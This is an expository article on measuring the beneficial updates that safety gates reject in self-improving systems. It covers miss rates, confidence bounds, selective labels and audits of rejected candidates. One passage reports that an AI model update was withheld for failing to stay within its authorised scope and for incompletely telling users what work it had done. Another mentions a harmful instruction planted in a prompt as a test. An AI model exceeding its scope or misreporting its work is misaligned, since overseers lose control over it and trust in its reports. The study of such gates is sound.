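# Measuring the Beneficial Updates That Safety Gates Reject in Learning Systems

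## Update gates and the two errors they make

An update gate is a rule that decides, from evidence, whether a proposed change to a learning system replaces the version in use. The system may be a robot's controller, an image classifier or a software agent built on a language model, and the change may be a retrained network, a code patch or a rewritten prompt. Engineers install gates because retraining does not reliably improve a system. A controller that learns a new task can lose the ability to perform an old one, and a change that did well in a short trial may have done so by chance.

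An update gate can accept a change that makes the system worse or reject one that would have made it better. Somebody may notice the first error, because the worse system is now running. The second leaves almost no evidence, because the old version keeps running and nobody sees what the rejected one would have done.

### The update cycle

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own practice, uses the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The arm's policy, the learned controller that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands, never produces the right recovery motion. A technician records new demonstrations and retrains the policy on them, perhaps in four variants with different training settings. Each variant is a *candidate*, and the policy already on the robot is the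 *incumbent*.

Screening then ranks the four variants using a simulator or a handful of development trials, and the best one goes forward. The gate should not count that evidence again, because when scores are noisy, the highest one is usually partly due to luck.

The gate then needs a *contract*, a set of thresholds fixed in advance that the candidate's true performance must meet. For the arm, the contract might require a success rate at least five percentage points higher on the troublesome grasp and no more than five points lower on any old one. The robot runs both candidate and incumbent on fresh trials, and the gate uses the results to accept or reject the candidate. If accepted, the candidate becomes the incumbent; otherwise the old policy stays. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, set out this procedure for robot policies and insist that engineers commit to the candidate,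 the tasks and the number of trials before the first trial runs.

After the gate's decision, the robot gathers its next experience with whichever policy the gate left in place, and the next round of training usually starts from that policy too. So the gate's decision in round three changes the candidates in round four. The loss from rejecting a beneficial update can therefore be larger than the update's own gain, if later improvements would have built on it, or smaller, if the next batch of demonstrations yields the same gain again.

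Decent evidence suggests that some gate is better than none. Luo and colleagues describe a study in which an optimizer program repeatedly revised the software around a robot agent. Accepting every revision degraded the agent within a few rounds. A champion–challenger rule, which accepts a revision only if it beats the current version, raised success on held-out simulated tasks from 51% to 67%. Another system in their survey, Robo-COP, reached 73.8% in simulation when it adopted a retrained policy only after verifying an improvement, compared with 65.8% when it retrained on a fixed schedule. These figures don't show how many good revisions the gates rejected.

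### Four outcomes

Call an update *beneficial* if its true performance meets the contract, whatever its test scores happened to be. Every candidate is then beneficial or not, and the system adopts it or does not. Suppose the arm goes through 100 rounds with one candidate in each, and 40 of the candidates are beneficial. (The numbers are invented.) An ordinary, fairly careful gate might produce this:

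| Ordinary gate | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial (40) | 28 gains kept | 12 false rejections |
| Not beneficial (60) | 3 false acceptances | 57 correct refusals |

A gate that accepts nothing produces this:

| Gate that accepts nothing | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial (40) | 0 gains kept | 40 false rejections |
| Not beneficial (60) | 0 false acceptances | 60 correct refusals |

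The ordinary gate adopted three bad updates, or 5% of the bad candidates. The other gate adopted none, but it never adopts anything, so it cannot make a false acceptance. The share of adoptions that were bad is 3 in 31 for the ordinary gate and undefined for the other, which made no adoptions. Only the top row shows the second gate's flaw, which is that it rejected every beneficial update, while the ordinary gate rejected 30%.

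*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the third measure to evaluate a gate that accepts a model update when a lower estimate of its gain, computed by resampling the available data, exceeds a margin. Across four main settings, false improvements made up 12.5% to 20.7% of accepted updates under a naive rule and 0% to 1.7% under the gate. The average gain per deployed update was 1.8 to 3.1 times that of the naive rule. These are good results for the accepted updates, but both figures divide by the number of accepted updates, so neither counts the useful updates that the gate rejected.

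How much a missed gain matters depends on what a bad adoption costs. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) puts both errors into one inequality. Let π be the share of proposals that are beneficial, G their average gain and L the average loss from the rest. Let the gate accept beneficial proposals with probability α and the others with probability β. The expected change per proposal is positive exactly when

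παG > (1 − π)βL.

In the invented example, π is 0.4, α is 0.7 and β is 0.05. If a beneficial update adds two points of success on average and any other update removes three, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.09, so the ordinary gate gains about half a point per round. Accepting everything would lose a full point per round. Accepting nothing would gain zero, which is better than having no gate but worse than having a reasonable one. If the average loss were 20 points instead, the right side would be 0.60, so the ordinary gate would lose slightly on average and freezing the system would be better. A gate that blocks many updates is therefore a mistake only when the gains it blocks outweigh the losses it prevents, and judging this requires an estimate of both.

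Adding more checks still trades fewer false acceptances for more false rejections. If a candidate must pass two tests that err independently, the tests' acceptance rates multiply for good and bad candidates alike. Two such tests that each accept 5% of bad candidates and 70% of good ones together accept 0.25% of the bad candidates and 49% of the good ones.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate *sound* if everything it accepts is a real improvement and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. Either property alone is trivial, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. They prove that no automated gate that always reaches a verdict can have both properties over all possible programs. The proof builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if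 the gate rejects it. This is a worst-case result, and they do not claim that it rules out useful gates in restricted settings. If the list of proposals is finite and each test has a time limit, an exhaustive search can be sound and can find an improvement whenever the list contains one, though only as measured by the time-limited score. The more ordinary problem for the robot arm is that its trials are noisy.

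### Noise, bounds and power

Suppose the incumbent truly succeeds on 70% of grasps and the candidate on 76%. An engineer tests each on 100 separate attempts. Chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about six points in either direction, so the better policy will look worse in roughly one such test out of six. This is *sampling noise*, and it flatters bad candidates as readily as it slanders good ones. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, report a change to an image classifier's training recipe that looked 2.9 points better when they trained with four random seeds. With twelve seeds and longer training it came out four points worse. (The longer training may explain part of the reversal.)

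A gate guards against gains inflated by noise with a *lower confidence bound*, which is the measured gain minus an allowance for noise. The allowance is large enough that, if the test were repeated many times, the bound would exceed the true gain at most a chosen fraction of the time, often 5%. This fraction is the *significance level*, usually written δ in this literature. With δ at 5%, a gate that accepts only when the bound is above zero will adopt a candidate with no real gain at most 5% of the time.

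*Power* is the probability that the gate accepts a candidate with a given true gain. In the example with 100 attempts per policy, the allowance is about ten points, so a candidate with a true gain of six points passes only if chance raises its measured gain enough, which happens about 25% of the time. With 1,000 attempts per policy, the allowance shrinks to a little over three points and the power rises to about 92%.

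The significance level does not limit false rejections. A gate with a 5% significance level may have a power of 92%, 25% or zero, and a gate that accepts nothing satisfies every significance level. An engineer chooses the level, but power also depends on the size of the gain, the noise, the number of trials, and how well the statistical method uses them.

Wu and colleagues tested for this by adding four points to a candidate's measured accuracy at the final test, so that it was better by construction. They compared two versions of their gate, which divided the permitted error among rounds differently. One version accepted the improvement at the first opportunity, while the other ran four final tests and accepted nothing. A single comparison is too little to estimate either version's power, but it shows that a gate with a valid guarantee can miss a known improvement.

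So far the gate has had two answers. With an upper confidence bound as well, the most the true gain could plausibly be, it can have three. Ma and Wu's rule works like this:

- **Accept** if every lower bound clears its threshold. The arm's gain on the new grasp lies between 6 and 14 points, the contract asks for 5, and the old grasps pass too.
- **Reject** if any upper bound falls short of its threshold. The gain lies between −3 and 4 points, so the candidate almost certainly fails the contract.
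- **Defer** otherwise. The gain lies between −2 and 12 points, and the trials have not settled the matter.

Wu and colleagues' gate has only the first two outputs, so it labels an unsettled case a rejection. This makes no difference to the arm's performance tomorrow, because the incumbent stays in either case, and a deferral counts as a false rejection if the candidate was beneficial. The distinction matters a good deal for what the engineer does next, because a deferred candidate may need only more trials, while a rejected one probably needs different training.

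### Rejecting an update is not blocking an action

Safety engineers also use "gate" for devices that intervene while a system is running. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists permission gates, sandboxes and run-time shields among the safeguards on an agent's actions, and treats release gating separately. A shield on the robot arm might override any command that would move the gripper into a forbidden region. Luo and colleagues describe run-time monitors, including one that predicts when the robot is likely to fail and calls for a human.

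An overly cautious shield blocks one movement, and the robot can try again a moment later with the same policy, whereas an overly cautious update gate leaves the robot with the old policy for every later movement and changes what it learns from. Accepting a harmful update also has a longer effect than allowing a harmful movement, since the update persists until someone reverses it. A shield cannot simply replace a gate. Luo and colleagues warn that a new policy may reach states or issue commands outside the assumptions on which engineers validated the shield, so admitting an update should include rechecking those assumptions.

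### From proof to test

The strictest gate in the literature is also one of the earliest. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a rewrite only after proving formally that doing so now yields higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search, so it does not accept a rewrite just because it offers a small gain.

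Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. He was not very worried about this, since humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That is fair about proofs but less convincing about improvements, because people often adopt changes based on trials without proving anything. Moser and colleagues have since made the limitation precise for a simple case, in which a program scores one if it stops with the right output and zero otherwise. To certify an improvement, the gate needs a proof that the current program fails, and that program may fail by running forever. No fixed, sound proof system can prove that a program runs forever in every case where it does, so the gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

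For a robot or a neural network, proof cannot be obtained. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a statistical test instead. The user sets a performance floor and a significance level δ, and the method uses logged data to search for a policy, with at most probability δ of returning one that falls below the floor. When no policy passes the test, the method returns "No Solution Found", which amounts to a deferral.

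Thomas and colleagues' results already contained the second error. They compared three ways of computing the lower bound. The strictest made no false assumptions, and it made no errors in simulated trials where 5% errors were allowed. They called this bound "overly conservative". On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strict bound with 50 recorded runs never changed the policy in 100 trials, though it did produce improvements with 900 runs.

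The guarantee also covered only one decision at a time. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad policy over any number of rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas's 2017 correction, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, changed the limit to kδ over k rounds. At δ = 5%, that limit reaches 100% by the twentieth round and no longer guarantees anything. Wu and colleagues' *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine) keeps Schmidhuber's cycle of self-revision but replaces proofs with tests and divides one total error allowance among all the rounds. This repairs the guarantee against false acceptances, but each round has a smaller allowance, which makes real gains harder to accept.

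In September 2026, Ma and Wu pointed out that a gate that accepts nothing can avoid all harmful updates while its learner makes no progress. They argue that an evaluation must also count the useful opportunities that survive the gate, at a stated budget of trials. They support this with a mathematical analysis and a small simulation, in which one standard gate admitted no updates at all, but they did not use a physical robot. Luo and colleagues took up the argument in a survey a month later and noted that no one had yet run a safety comparison on hardware. The count is difficult to make because a gate's log lists the candidates it refused, but someone has to run them to learn which were good.

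## Defining and counting a missed improvement

Counting missed improvements requires some choices even when the true gain of every rejected candidate is known. (In practice, an auditor has to estimate the gain, which introduces errors.) Suppose a candidate for the robot arm has a true gain of two points on the troublesome grasp. Rejecting it is correct if the contract requires a gain of five points, but is a miss if the contract requires only one. A miss rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the contract requires.

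### Fixing the contract

The minimum gain that counts as an improvement varies widely between studies. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) study language-model agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows, and they count any true gain above zero. *BRIDGE* uses a minimum of half a point, and Ma and Wu use five points. A high minimum makes sense when replacing the running system is costly or risky. It makes less sense to set the minimum to match what the gate can detect, because a cautious gate mostly misses small gains, and excluding them will usually lower its miss rate.

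Most updates change several things at once, so the contract must also state how much loss is acceptable. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls a new version of a diagnostic program acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than a set margin on the others. Suppose a version detects four percentage points more of the true cases but also wrongly flags three percentage points more of the healthy patients. Rejecting it is a miss if the margin is five points, but correct if the margin is two.

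*RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve their own equation solvers, sets more conditions. Average error must fall by more than 0.5%, no class of problems may get more than 5% worse on average, and the solver must still pass every class it already passes. These thresholds apply to measured errors, whereas a contract concerns true performance. A separate rule protects training cases that the solver already passes, but the benchmark's software can waive it for one round after it has blocked two rounds in a row. An auditor should ignore such waivers, because otherwise the same candidate could count as bad in round four and as a missed improvement in round five.

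The thresholds for the two errors can differ. Under Gao and colleagues' gate, a true loss equal to or greater than a tolerance, ε, is unacceptable, a smaller loss or no change is tolerated, and any true gain is an improvement. In their experiments ε was ten points, so adopting a candidate that lost four points was not an error under the gate's guarantee, and rejecting it was not a miss. They also report a stricter count, in which every adoption that brings no gain is an error.

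Measuring a gain also requires a reference policy. The incumbent is the natural choice, but repeatedly comparing new versions with the incumbent can let performance decline. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose every new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on another, with the two measures swapping places each time. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before it, yet after two steps both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. An approval policy that compared each version only with the latest approved one allowed performance to decline steadily, an effect known from drug trials as *bio-creep*. An auditor using the same reference would count every rejection of another such version as a missed improvement. Feng and colleagues' own policies compare a new version with every version approved so far, so fewer candidates qualify as beneficial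 and fewer can be missed.

Comparing only with the original policy has a different flaw because it does not protect later gains. Ma and Wu give a made-up example in which success on a task starts at 30%, rises to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last policy is four points below the first, so a five-point tolerance measured from the original would permit the 64-point fall. Ma and Wu instead compare the new policy with the incumbent on the new task and with a stored reference policy on each old task. After adopting a new policy, they make it the reference for any old task on which the lower confidence bound shows it is at least as good as the current reference.

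Whether a rejected update counts as a missed improvement also depends on the cases used to evaluate it. Ma and Wu gave each simulated task 4,096 starting conditions and ran every candidate on all of them, so their labels are exact for those conditions but don't establish performance on others. Outside a simulator, the cases may change over time. Feng and colleagues allow for this by averaging a version's performance over a window of time, but they warn that if the ranking of versions changes often, an approval that looks bad at one point may look very good at the next. In that situation, whether a rejection counts as a miss depends on when performance is measured.

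A candidate that ties the incumbent fails a five-point minimum, but with a minimum of zero the auditor has to decide how to classify a tie. *BRIDGE* counts adopting one as an error, because replacing a running model has a cost and a risk even if nothing improves. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested prompt changes to small language models and reported both *false commits*, which are adoptions with a measured change of zero or less, and *harmful commits*, which are adoptions with a measured change below zero. When a rule kept any prompt that scored higher on a small test set, 30% of its adoptions on a three-billion-parameter model were false commits but only 10% were harmful, so about two-thirds of the false commits were ties. Some of these ties may be small differences that the 120-problem audit could not detect.

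A deferred candidate may be adopted two rounds later after further trials, so deferral needs a deadline after which the candidate counts as rejected. ZayxShawn's gate treats a candidate as rejected when its trial budget runs out. Feng and colleagues give each version a maximum waiting time, after which the approval policy stops considering it. Either convention works for counting misses if the auditor chooses it beforehand and reports delays separately.

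### Counting rounds or candidates

Let Oₜ be 1 if round t offered at least one beneficial candidate and 0 otherwise. Let Hₜ be 1 if the system adopted a beneficial candidate in that round and 0 otherwise. Over a series of rounds,

miss rate = Σ Oₜ(1 − Hₜ) / Σ Oₜ.

The top of the fraction counts missed opportunities and the bottom counts opportunities.

Ma and Wu explain why missed improvements should be counted by round rather than by candidate. Suppose retraining produces four variants of the arm's policy, all four meet the contract, and the gate adopts one. The arm can run only one policy, so nothing has gone wrong. But the candidate-level miss rate is 75%, because three of the four beneficial candidates were not adopted. The round-level rate is zero misses in one opportunity. With the candidate-level rate, an engineer could make a perfect gate look worse just by training more good variants.

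This reasoning assumes that only one of the candidates can be accepted. *SAGE* (2026) describes agents that revise a stored skill through batches of small edits, with a baseline gate that keeps or discards each edit separately. If two edits repair different faults, keeping one does not make the other redundant, so it is better to count by edit than by round. Two edits that repair the same fault are closer to one opportunity.

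A system can also miss an opportunity without a false rejection. If screening passes over three good variants and sends the gate the only bad one, the gate correctly rejects it, and the missed opportunity is due to the screening. A system can even miss opportunities while accepting everything. In Ma and Wu's simulation, a rule that always adopted a policy fine-tuned on the newest task missed 154 of 155 opportunities, because the policies it adopted almost never met the contract.

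The round-level rate does not measure the size of the gain. If the four variants would gain 6, 7, 8 and 20 points and the gate adopts the one that gains 6, the round counts as a success, even though the arm is 14 points worse than it could have been.

### Ten rounds and two gates

The invented log below shows how the usual measures behave. A lenient gate and a strict gate receive the same candidates, and each may adopt one per round. The contract requires a gain of at least five points, and no candidate loses too much on old tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, each candidate adds the same gain regardless of which version is running.

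| Round | True gains on offer | Lenient gate adopts | Strict gate adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6, +15 | +6 | +15 |
| 2 | +2 | +2 | nothing |
| 3 | +8 | +8 | nothing (defers) |
| 4 | −4 | nothing | nothing |
| 5 | +6 | +6 | nothing |
| 6 | −3 | −3 | +8, held over from round 3 |
| 7 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| 8 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 9 | +6, −6 | −6 | nothing |
| 10 | +6 | +6 | nothing |

Six rounds (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10) had a beneficial candidate. The results below use the end of each round as the deadline and include a gate that accepts nothing, for comparison.

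| Measure | Lenient | Strict | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 1/6 = 17% | 4/6 = 67% | 6/6 = 100% |
| False acceptances among adoptions | 3/8 = 38% | 0/3 = 0% | 0/0, undefined |
| Harmful candidates adopted | 2/3 = 67% | 0/3 = 0% | 0/3 = 0% |
| Yield (adoptions per round) | 8/10 = 80% | 3/10 = 30% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Total gain | 31 points | 35 points | 0 points |
| Gain-weighted misses | 15/53 = 28% | 26/53 = 49% | 53/53 = 100% |
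| Average gain in use | 20.5 points | 23.8 points | 0 points |

The most common measure in this literature is the share of adoptions that are false acceptances. Gao and colleagues call their version the *false evolution rate*. It indicates how far the owner can trust an update that has passed. The share of offered harmful candidates that the gate adopts measures how well the gate protects against bad proposals. False acceptances and harmful adoptions need separate counts because an update can break the contract without harming anyone, as the lenient gate's round 2 adoption did by gaining only two points. The same thing happened in Ma and Wu's simulation, where 15 of the 256 updates from a rule that retrained on old and new tasks together broke the contract, all because they gained too little.

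Yield, which Ma and Wu call *coverage*, counts both good and bad adoptions. Total gain is the sum of the true changes from all adoptions, including losses. Gain-weighted misses correct the flaw in the round-level rate. For each opportunity, the shortfall is the largest beneficial gain on offer minus the gain of any beneficial candidate adopted. The measure is the sum of these shortfalls divided by the sum of the largest gains. In round 1, the lenient gate chose +6 over +15, which doesn't raise its round-level miss rate but adds nine points to its sum of shortfalls.

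Only the last row of the table reflects delay. Feng and colleagues measure an approval policy by its *cumulative utility*, the average performance over time of whichever version is in use. The table applies the same idea to gains over the starting version, counting each adoption from the round in which it happens. The strict gate adopted the round-3 candidate three rounds late and lost eight points in each of those rounds, which lowered its ten-round average by 2.4 points. The delay did not change its total gain. With a three-round deadline, the gate's miss rate would be 3/6, or 50%.

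The lenient gate is better by miss rate, yield and gain-weighted misses. The strict gate is better by both error rates, total gain and average gain, because it caught the two largest improvements and avoided nine points of harm. Average gain is probably closest to what the arm's owner wants, but it does not show whether a poor result came from rejecting good candidates, adopting bad ones or having few good ones to choose from. The miss rate and the share of harmful candidates adopted help diagnose this.

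Changing the minimum gain can reverse which gate has the lower miss rate, even if every decision stays the same. With a minimum of one point, round 2 becomes an opportunity, and the lenient gate misses 14% of opportunities while the strict gate misses 71%. With a minimum of ten points, only rounds 1 and 7 count as opportunities. The strict gate misses neither, and the lenient gate misses one.

In real experiments too, neither a low miss rate nor a high error rate determines how much a system learns. Gao and colleagues ran several gates for 30 rounds on a question-answering benchmark, with five repetitions. In one setting, a rule that accepted any higher score adopted 40% of the improving candidates, compared with 18% for their own gate. The rule still produced a smaller gain, 7.9 points against 11.6, and 65% of its adoptions brought no improvement. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, a similar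 rule gained 18 points against the statistical gate's 14, even though 17% of its adoptions were harmful.

In Ma and Wu's closed-loop runs, each gate's decisions changed which candidates it received next, so the number of opportunities, which is the denominator of the miss rate, differed between gates. It ranged from 155 to 241 in 256 rounds, depending on the rule. A difference in miss rate between two such runs may partly reflect differences in the candidates each gate received.

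### Empty denominators

Ma and Wu print a dash for the share of bad adoptions when a gate adopts nothing, because the share is undefined. Gao and colleagues divide by the number of adoptions or by one, whichever is larger, so the result is 0%. One gate in their comparison, a version of Wu and colleagues' statistical gate, accepted no updates in any of 30 runs. It received perfect scores of 0.00% for false adoptions and 0.00 for its largest fall in performance. Its failure is visible only in the columns for gain and for improving candidates accepted, which are also zero. The same convention can unfairly penalize a flawless gate, because Gao and colleagues' acceptance rate for improvements is zero in a run that offers no improving candidates.

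When no update passes the gate, *BRIDGE* leaves the rate undefined but sets its upper confidence bound to 100%. This is sensible because a gate with no adoptions provides no evidence that its adoptions are safe.

Feng and colleagues add one to the denominator to avoid the division by zero. They count only versions that the policy has designated as better than the previous benchmark, because if every approval counted, a manufacturer could switch back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other. Each switch would add an approval and lower the share of bad approvals.

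Another solution is to divide by all runs. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that return either a new treatment policy or the existing one. It reports a mistake rate, the probability of returning a worse policy, and an improvement rate, the probability of returning a better one. Both are always defined, and a method that always kept the existing policy would score 0% on each. But an improvement rate of 30% could be excellent or poor, depending on how many runs offered an improvement to find. The miss rate accounts for this by dividing by opportunities, but it is undefined when there are none.

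Even a well-defined error rate among adoptions does not measure misses. If the log had 100 more rounds, each offering one beneficial candidate that the strict gate rejects, the gate's false acceptances among adoptions would remain at 0 out of 3, while its miss rate would rise from 67% to 98%. In real data too, methods with similar error rates can deliver very different numbers of useful updates. On the eleven new datasets in *BRIDGE*, the paper's gate and a simpler holdout test had false-improvement rates of 1.1% and 1.3%, but the gate delivered 24.9 updates above the minimum gain per 100 decisions and the holdout test only 13.4.

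## Finding out what rejected updates would have done

Nobody deploys a rejected update, so nobody observes how much it would have helped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot arm's gate runs for 200 rounds with one candidate in each. It adopts 40 candidates, of which 36 prove beneficial, and rejects or defers the other 160. From the log alone, the number of missed improvements could be anything from 0 to 160, which puts the miss rate between 0% and 82% (160/196). To narrow that range, someone has to run the rejected candidates or reconstruct how they would have done.

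Companies that release language models face the same gap. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI never released the model generally, so deployment data cannot show how much this improvement would have helped users. Data on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, cannot show it either, because that is a different model. This does not count against the decision, because if the contract requires a model to stay within scope, an update that truly breaks that condition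 is not beneficial, however useful its other changes are.

### Bail, loans and selective labels

Statisticians call this gap the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes it with bail decisions, where a court sees whether defendants return only for those the judge releases. Judges do not release people at random, so a predictive model tested only on released defendants may look better or worse than it is. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives commercial examples, such as a lender that observes repayment only on the loans it makes and an employer that observes job performance only in the people it hires.

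Credit scorers try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes as assigning labels to rejected cases. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) surveys several methods. Augmentation reweights the accepted applicants to represent the rejected ones. Heckman's two-stage model estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's default together. A lender can also buy information about rejected applicants from a credit bureau, though this isn't realistic for every lender. Inferred labels are an awkward basis for judging the inference, so the self-learning paper proposes an evaluation measure that doesn't use them.

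Whether accepted cases can stand in for rejected ones depends on how the lender chose. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) writes a = 1 if the lender accepted an applicant, X for the applicant's recorded attributes and y for repayment. Labels are *missing at random* if

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X),

which means that among applicants with the same recorded attributes, acceptance has nothing to do with repayment. A clerk can break this condition by overruling a favourable score because of a court judgment for debt, if the judgment is not among the recorded attributes.

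A second condition is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case must have a real chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses both conditions to obtain a single answer from selectively labelled data. When the decision-maker saw unrecorded information, the paper obtains only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of loss.

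An automated update gate usually meets the first condition but fails the second, while a human release committee can fail both. The automated gate's decisions depend only on logged test results, so no unrecorded hunch affects them. But the gate rejects every candidate whose lower bound falls short, so no such candidate is ever deployed, and we can only estimate what the rejected updates would have done by extrapolating from the adopted ones.

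Unlike a lender, who cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid without making the loan, the gate's owner can run a rejected policy again later. This requires saving the policy, the incumbent it would have replaced and the evidence the gate used.

Differences in strictness can also help show what rejected updates would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare algorithms with judges, in a method called *contraction*. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes for those people are on record. *BRIDGE* allows a similar comparison between gates, because its naive rule accepts every positive gain on validation data. Among accepted changes with a measured gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64%, depending on the setting, brought no improvement on separate data, while the other 36% to 62% did. The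 paper's own gate is built to reject small, uncertain gains, so it probably rejects many real ones, though a good share of those may be below its half-point minimum.

### Running rejected candidates on stored cases

The most complete audit runs every rejected candidate, and the incumbent it would have replaced, on every case in a fixed bank, as Ma and Wu did with their 4,096 starting conditions per task. On hardware the labels would be less exact than in their simulator, because the same grasp may succeed once and fail the next time. The method also takes many runs. Ma and Wu's audit used more runs than they allowed any gate, and they counted the audit's runs separately.

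Simulated cases can badly mislead an auditor if the simulator is wrong and was also used to produce the candidates. In a second experiment, Ma and Wu fitted a straight-line model of motion to data from small actions, although the true response was curved. They then searched for actions that succeeded in the model. After 256 search steps, the success rate in the model exceeded the true rate by 40.8 percentage points. The gap was 41.9 points on fresh random cases drawn from the same model. When the true response was a straight line, both gaps were below half a point. New cases from the simulator that shaped the candidates are therefore not independent evidence, and an auditor who relies on them may count correct rejections as missed improvements.

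More often, the auditor sets aside a sample of real cases before the updates begin. *BRIDGE* keeps a "locked reference", a set of labelled records used only for scoring. ZayxShawn's 120 audit problems serve the same purpose. *Fresh held-out cases* measure an update's average gain over the population they came from, within sampling error. They fail when that population has changed by the time the system runs, or when copies of the cases have leaked into training.

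Sampling error is considerable with 120 problems. If the old and new prompts disagree on a tenth of the problems and the new one is truly two points better, the audit will still show a loss or no gain nearly 30% of the time. ZayxShawn therefore treats the audit labels as estimates, not ground truth. In one set of experiments, the audit also turned off the random sampling that the agent normally used to choose its words. This removed a source of noise, but it meant the audit measured something slightly different from the agent's performance in use.

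*Planted improvements* show only how often the gate accepts a gain of known size. Wu and colleagues planted one by raising a measured score, and ZayxShawn did so by hiding a harmful instruction in the starting prompt for the learner to remove. For the robot arm, an engineer could handicap the incumbent in a test copy of the system and offer the original policy as the candidate. If the gate accepts 14 of 20 six-point improvements planted this way, its estimated power is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%.

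If natural improvements are as easy to detect as planted ones, and the gate accepts 70% of both, then its 36 beneficial adoptions imply about 51 beneficial candidates, of which it rejected about 15. If natural improvements are smaller, or come with slight losses on old tasks, the gate will miss more than that.

### Learning from live use

*Shadow running* feeds live inputs to both the rejected candidate and the incumbent, and records the candidate's outputs without acting on them. It suits a program that reads medical scans, because the auditor can score both versions on the same patients once doctors have established the diagnosis. Labelling is usually the expensive part, and *BRIDGE* cites an earlier method that needs labels only where the two versions disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree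 on 5% of 10,000 scans, the auditor needs 500 labels instead of 10,000.

Shadow running becomes unreliable when outputs affect what happens next. The arm's camera shows the result of the incumbent's last movement. Once the two policies choose different movements, the rejected policy is responding to a scene it would not have produced. Selective labels can also be a problem in shadow running. If doctors biopsy only the patients the incumbent flags, they may never learn the diagnosis of a patient only the candidate flagged.

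A *limited randomised rollout* lets the candidate act on a small, randomly chosen share of real cases. Random assignment makes these cases comparable on average to the rest, even in ways nobody recorded, so the difference in results identifies the candidate's effect in actual use during the trial. Random assignment also restores the overlap that the gate removed. *Fighting Sampling Bias* leaves random acceptance out of its analysis of lending, presumably because few banks would lend at random.

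Rollouts are slow when the candidate handles a small share of the work. Reliably detecting a rise from 70% to 76% took about 1,000 attempts per policy in the earlier example, and a candidate that handles 1% of the work reaches 1,000 only after 100,000 attempts overall. The two policies can also interfere with each other. If both pick objects from one bin and the candidate takes the easy ones, the incumbent is left with the hard ones and looks worse than it is. The engineer must also keep the candidate's experience out of the training data, or the learner will benefit from an update that the gate rejected.

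*Evaluation from logs* uses records of the incumbent's actions to estimate what the candidate would have achieved, without a live trial. One method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the candidate would choose more often than the incumbent did. Such estimates can identify the candidate's performance if the incumbent acted with some randomness and at least occasionally did whatever the candidate would do. They fail for the update that began this example, because the arm's old policy never produced the recovery motion and the logs contain no outcomes of that motion to reweight.

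These methods measure only the gain from the rejected update itself. They don't show which candidates the learner would have produced next if the gate had accepted it.

### A sampled audit

Auditing all 160 rejected candidates from the 200-round run may cost too much. A random sample will do for an estimate, provided that every rejected candidate has the same chance of selection. Suppose the auditor draws 40 at random and finds that 10 were beneficial. That is 25% of the sample, so the estimate for all 160 is

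0.25 × 160 = 40 missed improvements.

Each round had only one candidate, so each of these is a missed opportunity. Adding the 36 beneficial adoptions gives 76 opportunities, and the miss rate is

40 / (36 + 40) = 53%.

The 25% is the share of refusals that were mistakes, which is different from the miss rate, the share of good candidates that the gate refuses. If most candidates are bad, only a small share of refusals can be mistakes even when the gate refuses most of the good candidates.

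The 25% estimate comes from only 40 audits, so it could be fairly inaccurate. For a result of 10 in 40, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions that Ma and Wu also use inside their gate, runs from 12.7% to 41.2%. More misses always mean a higher miss rate, so the auditor can find a range for the miss rate by repeating the calculation with each end of the interval.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
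|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial share of rejected candidates | 12.7% | 25% | 41.2% |
| Missed improvements | 20.3 | 40 | 65.9 |
| Opportunities | 56.3 | 76 | 101.9 |
| Miss rate | 36% | 53% | 65% |

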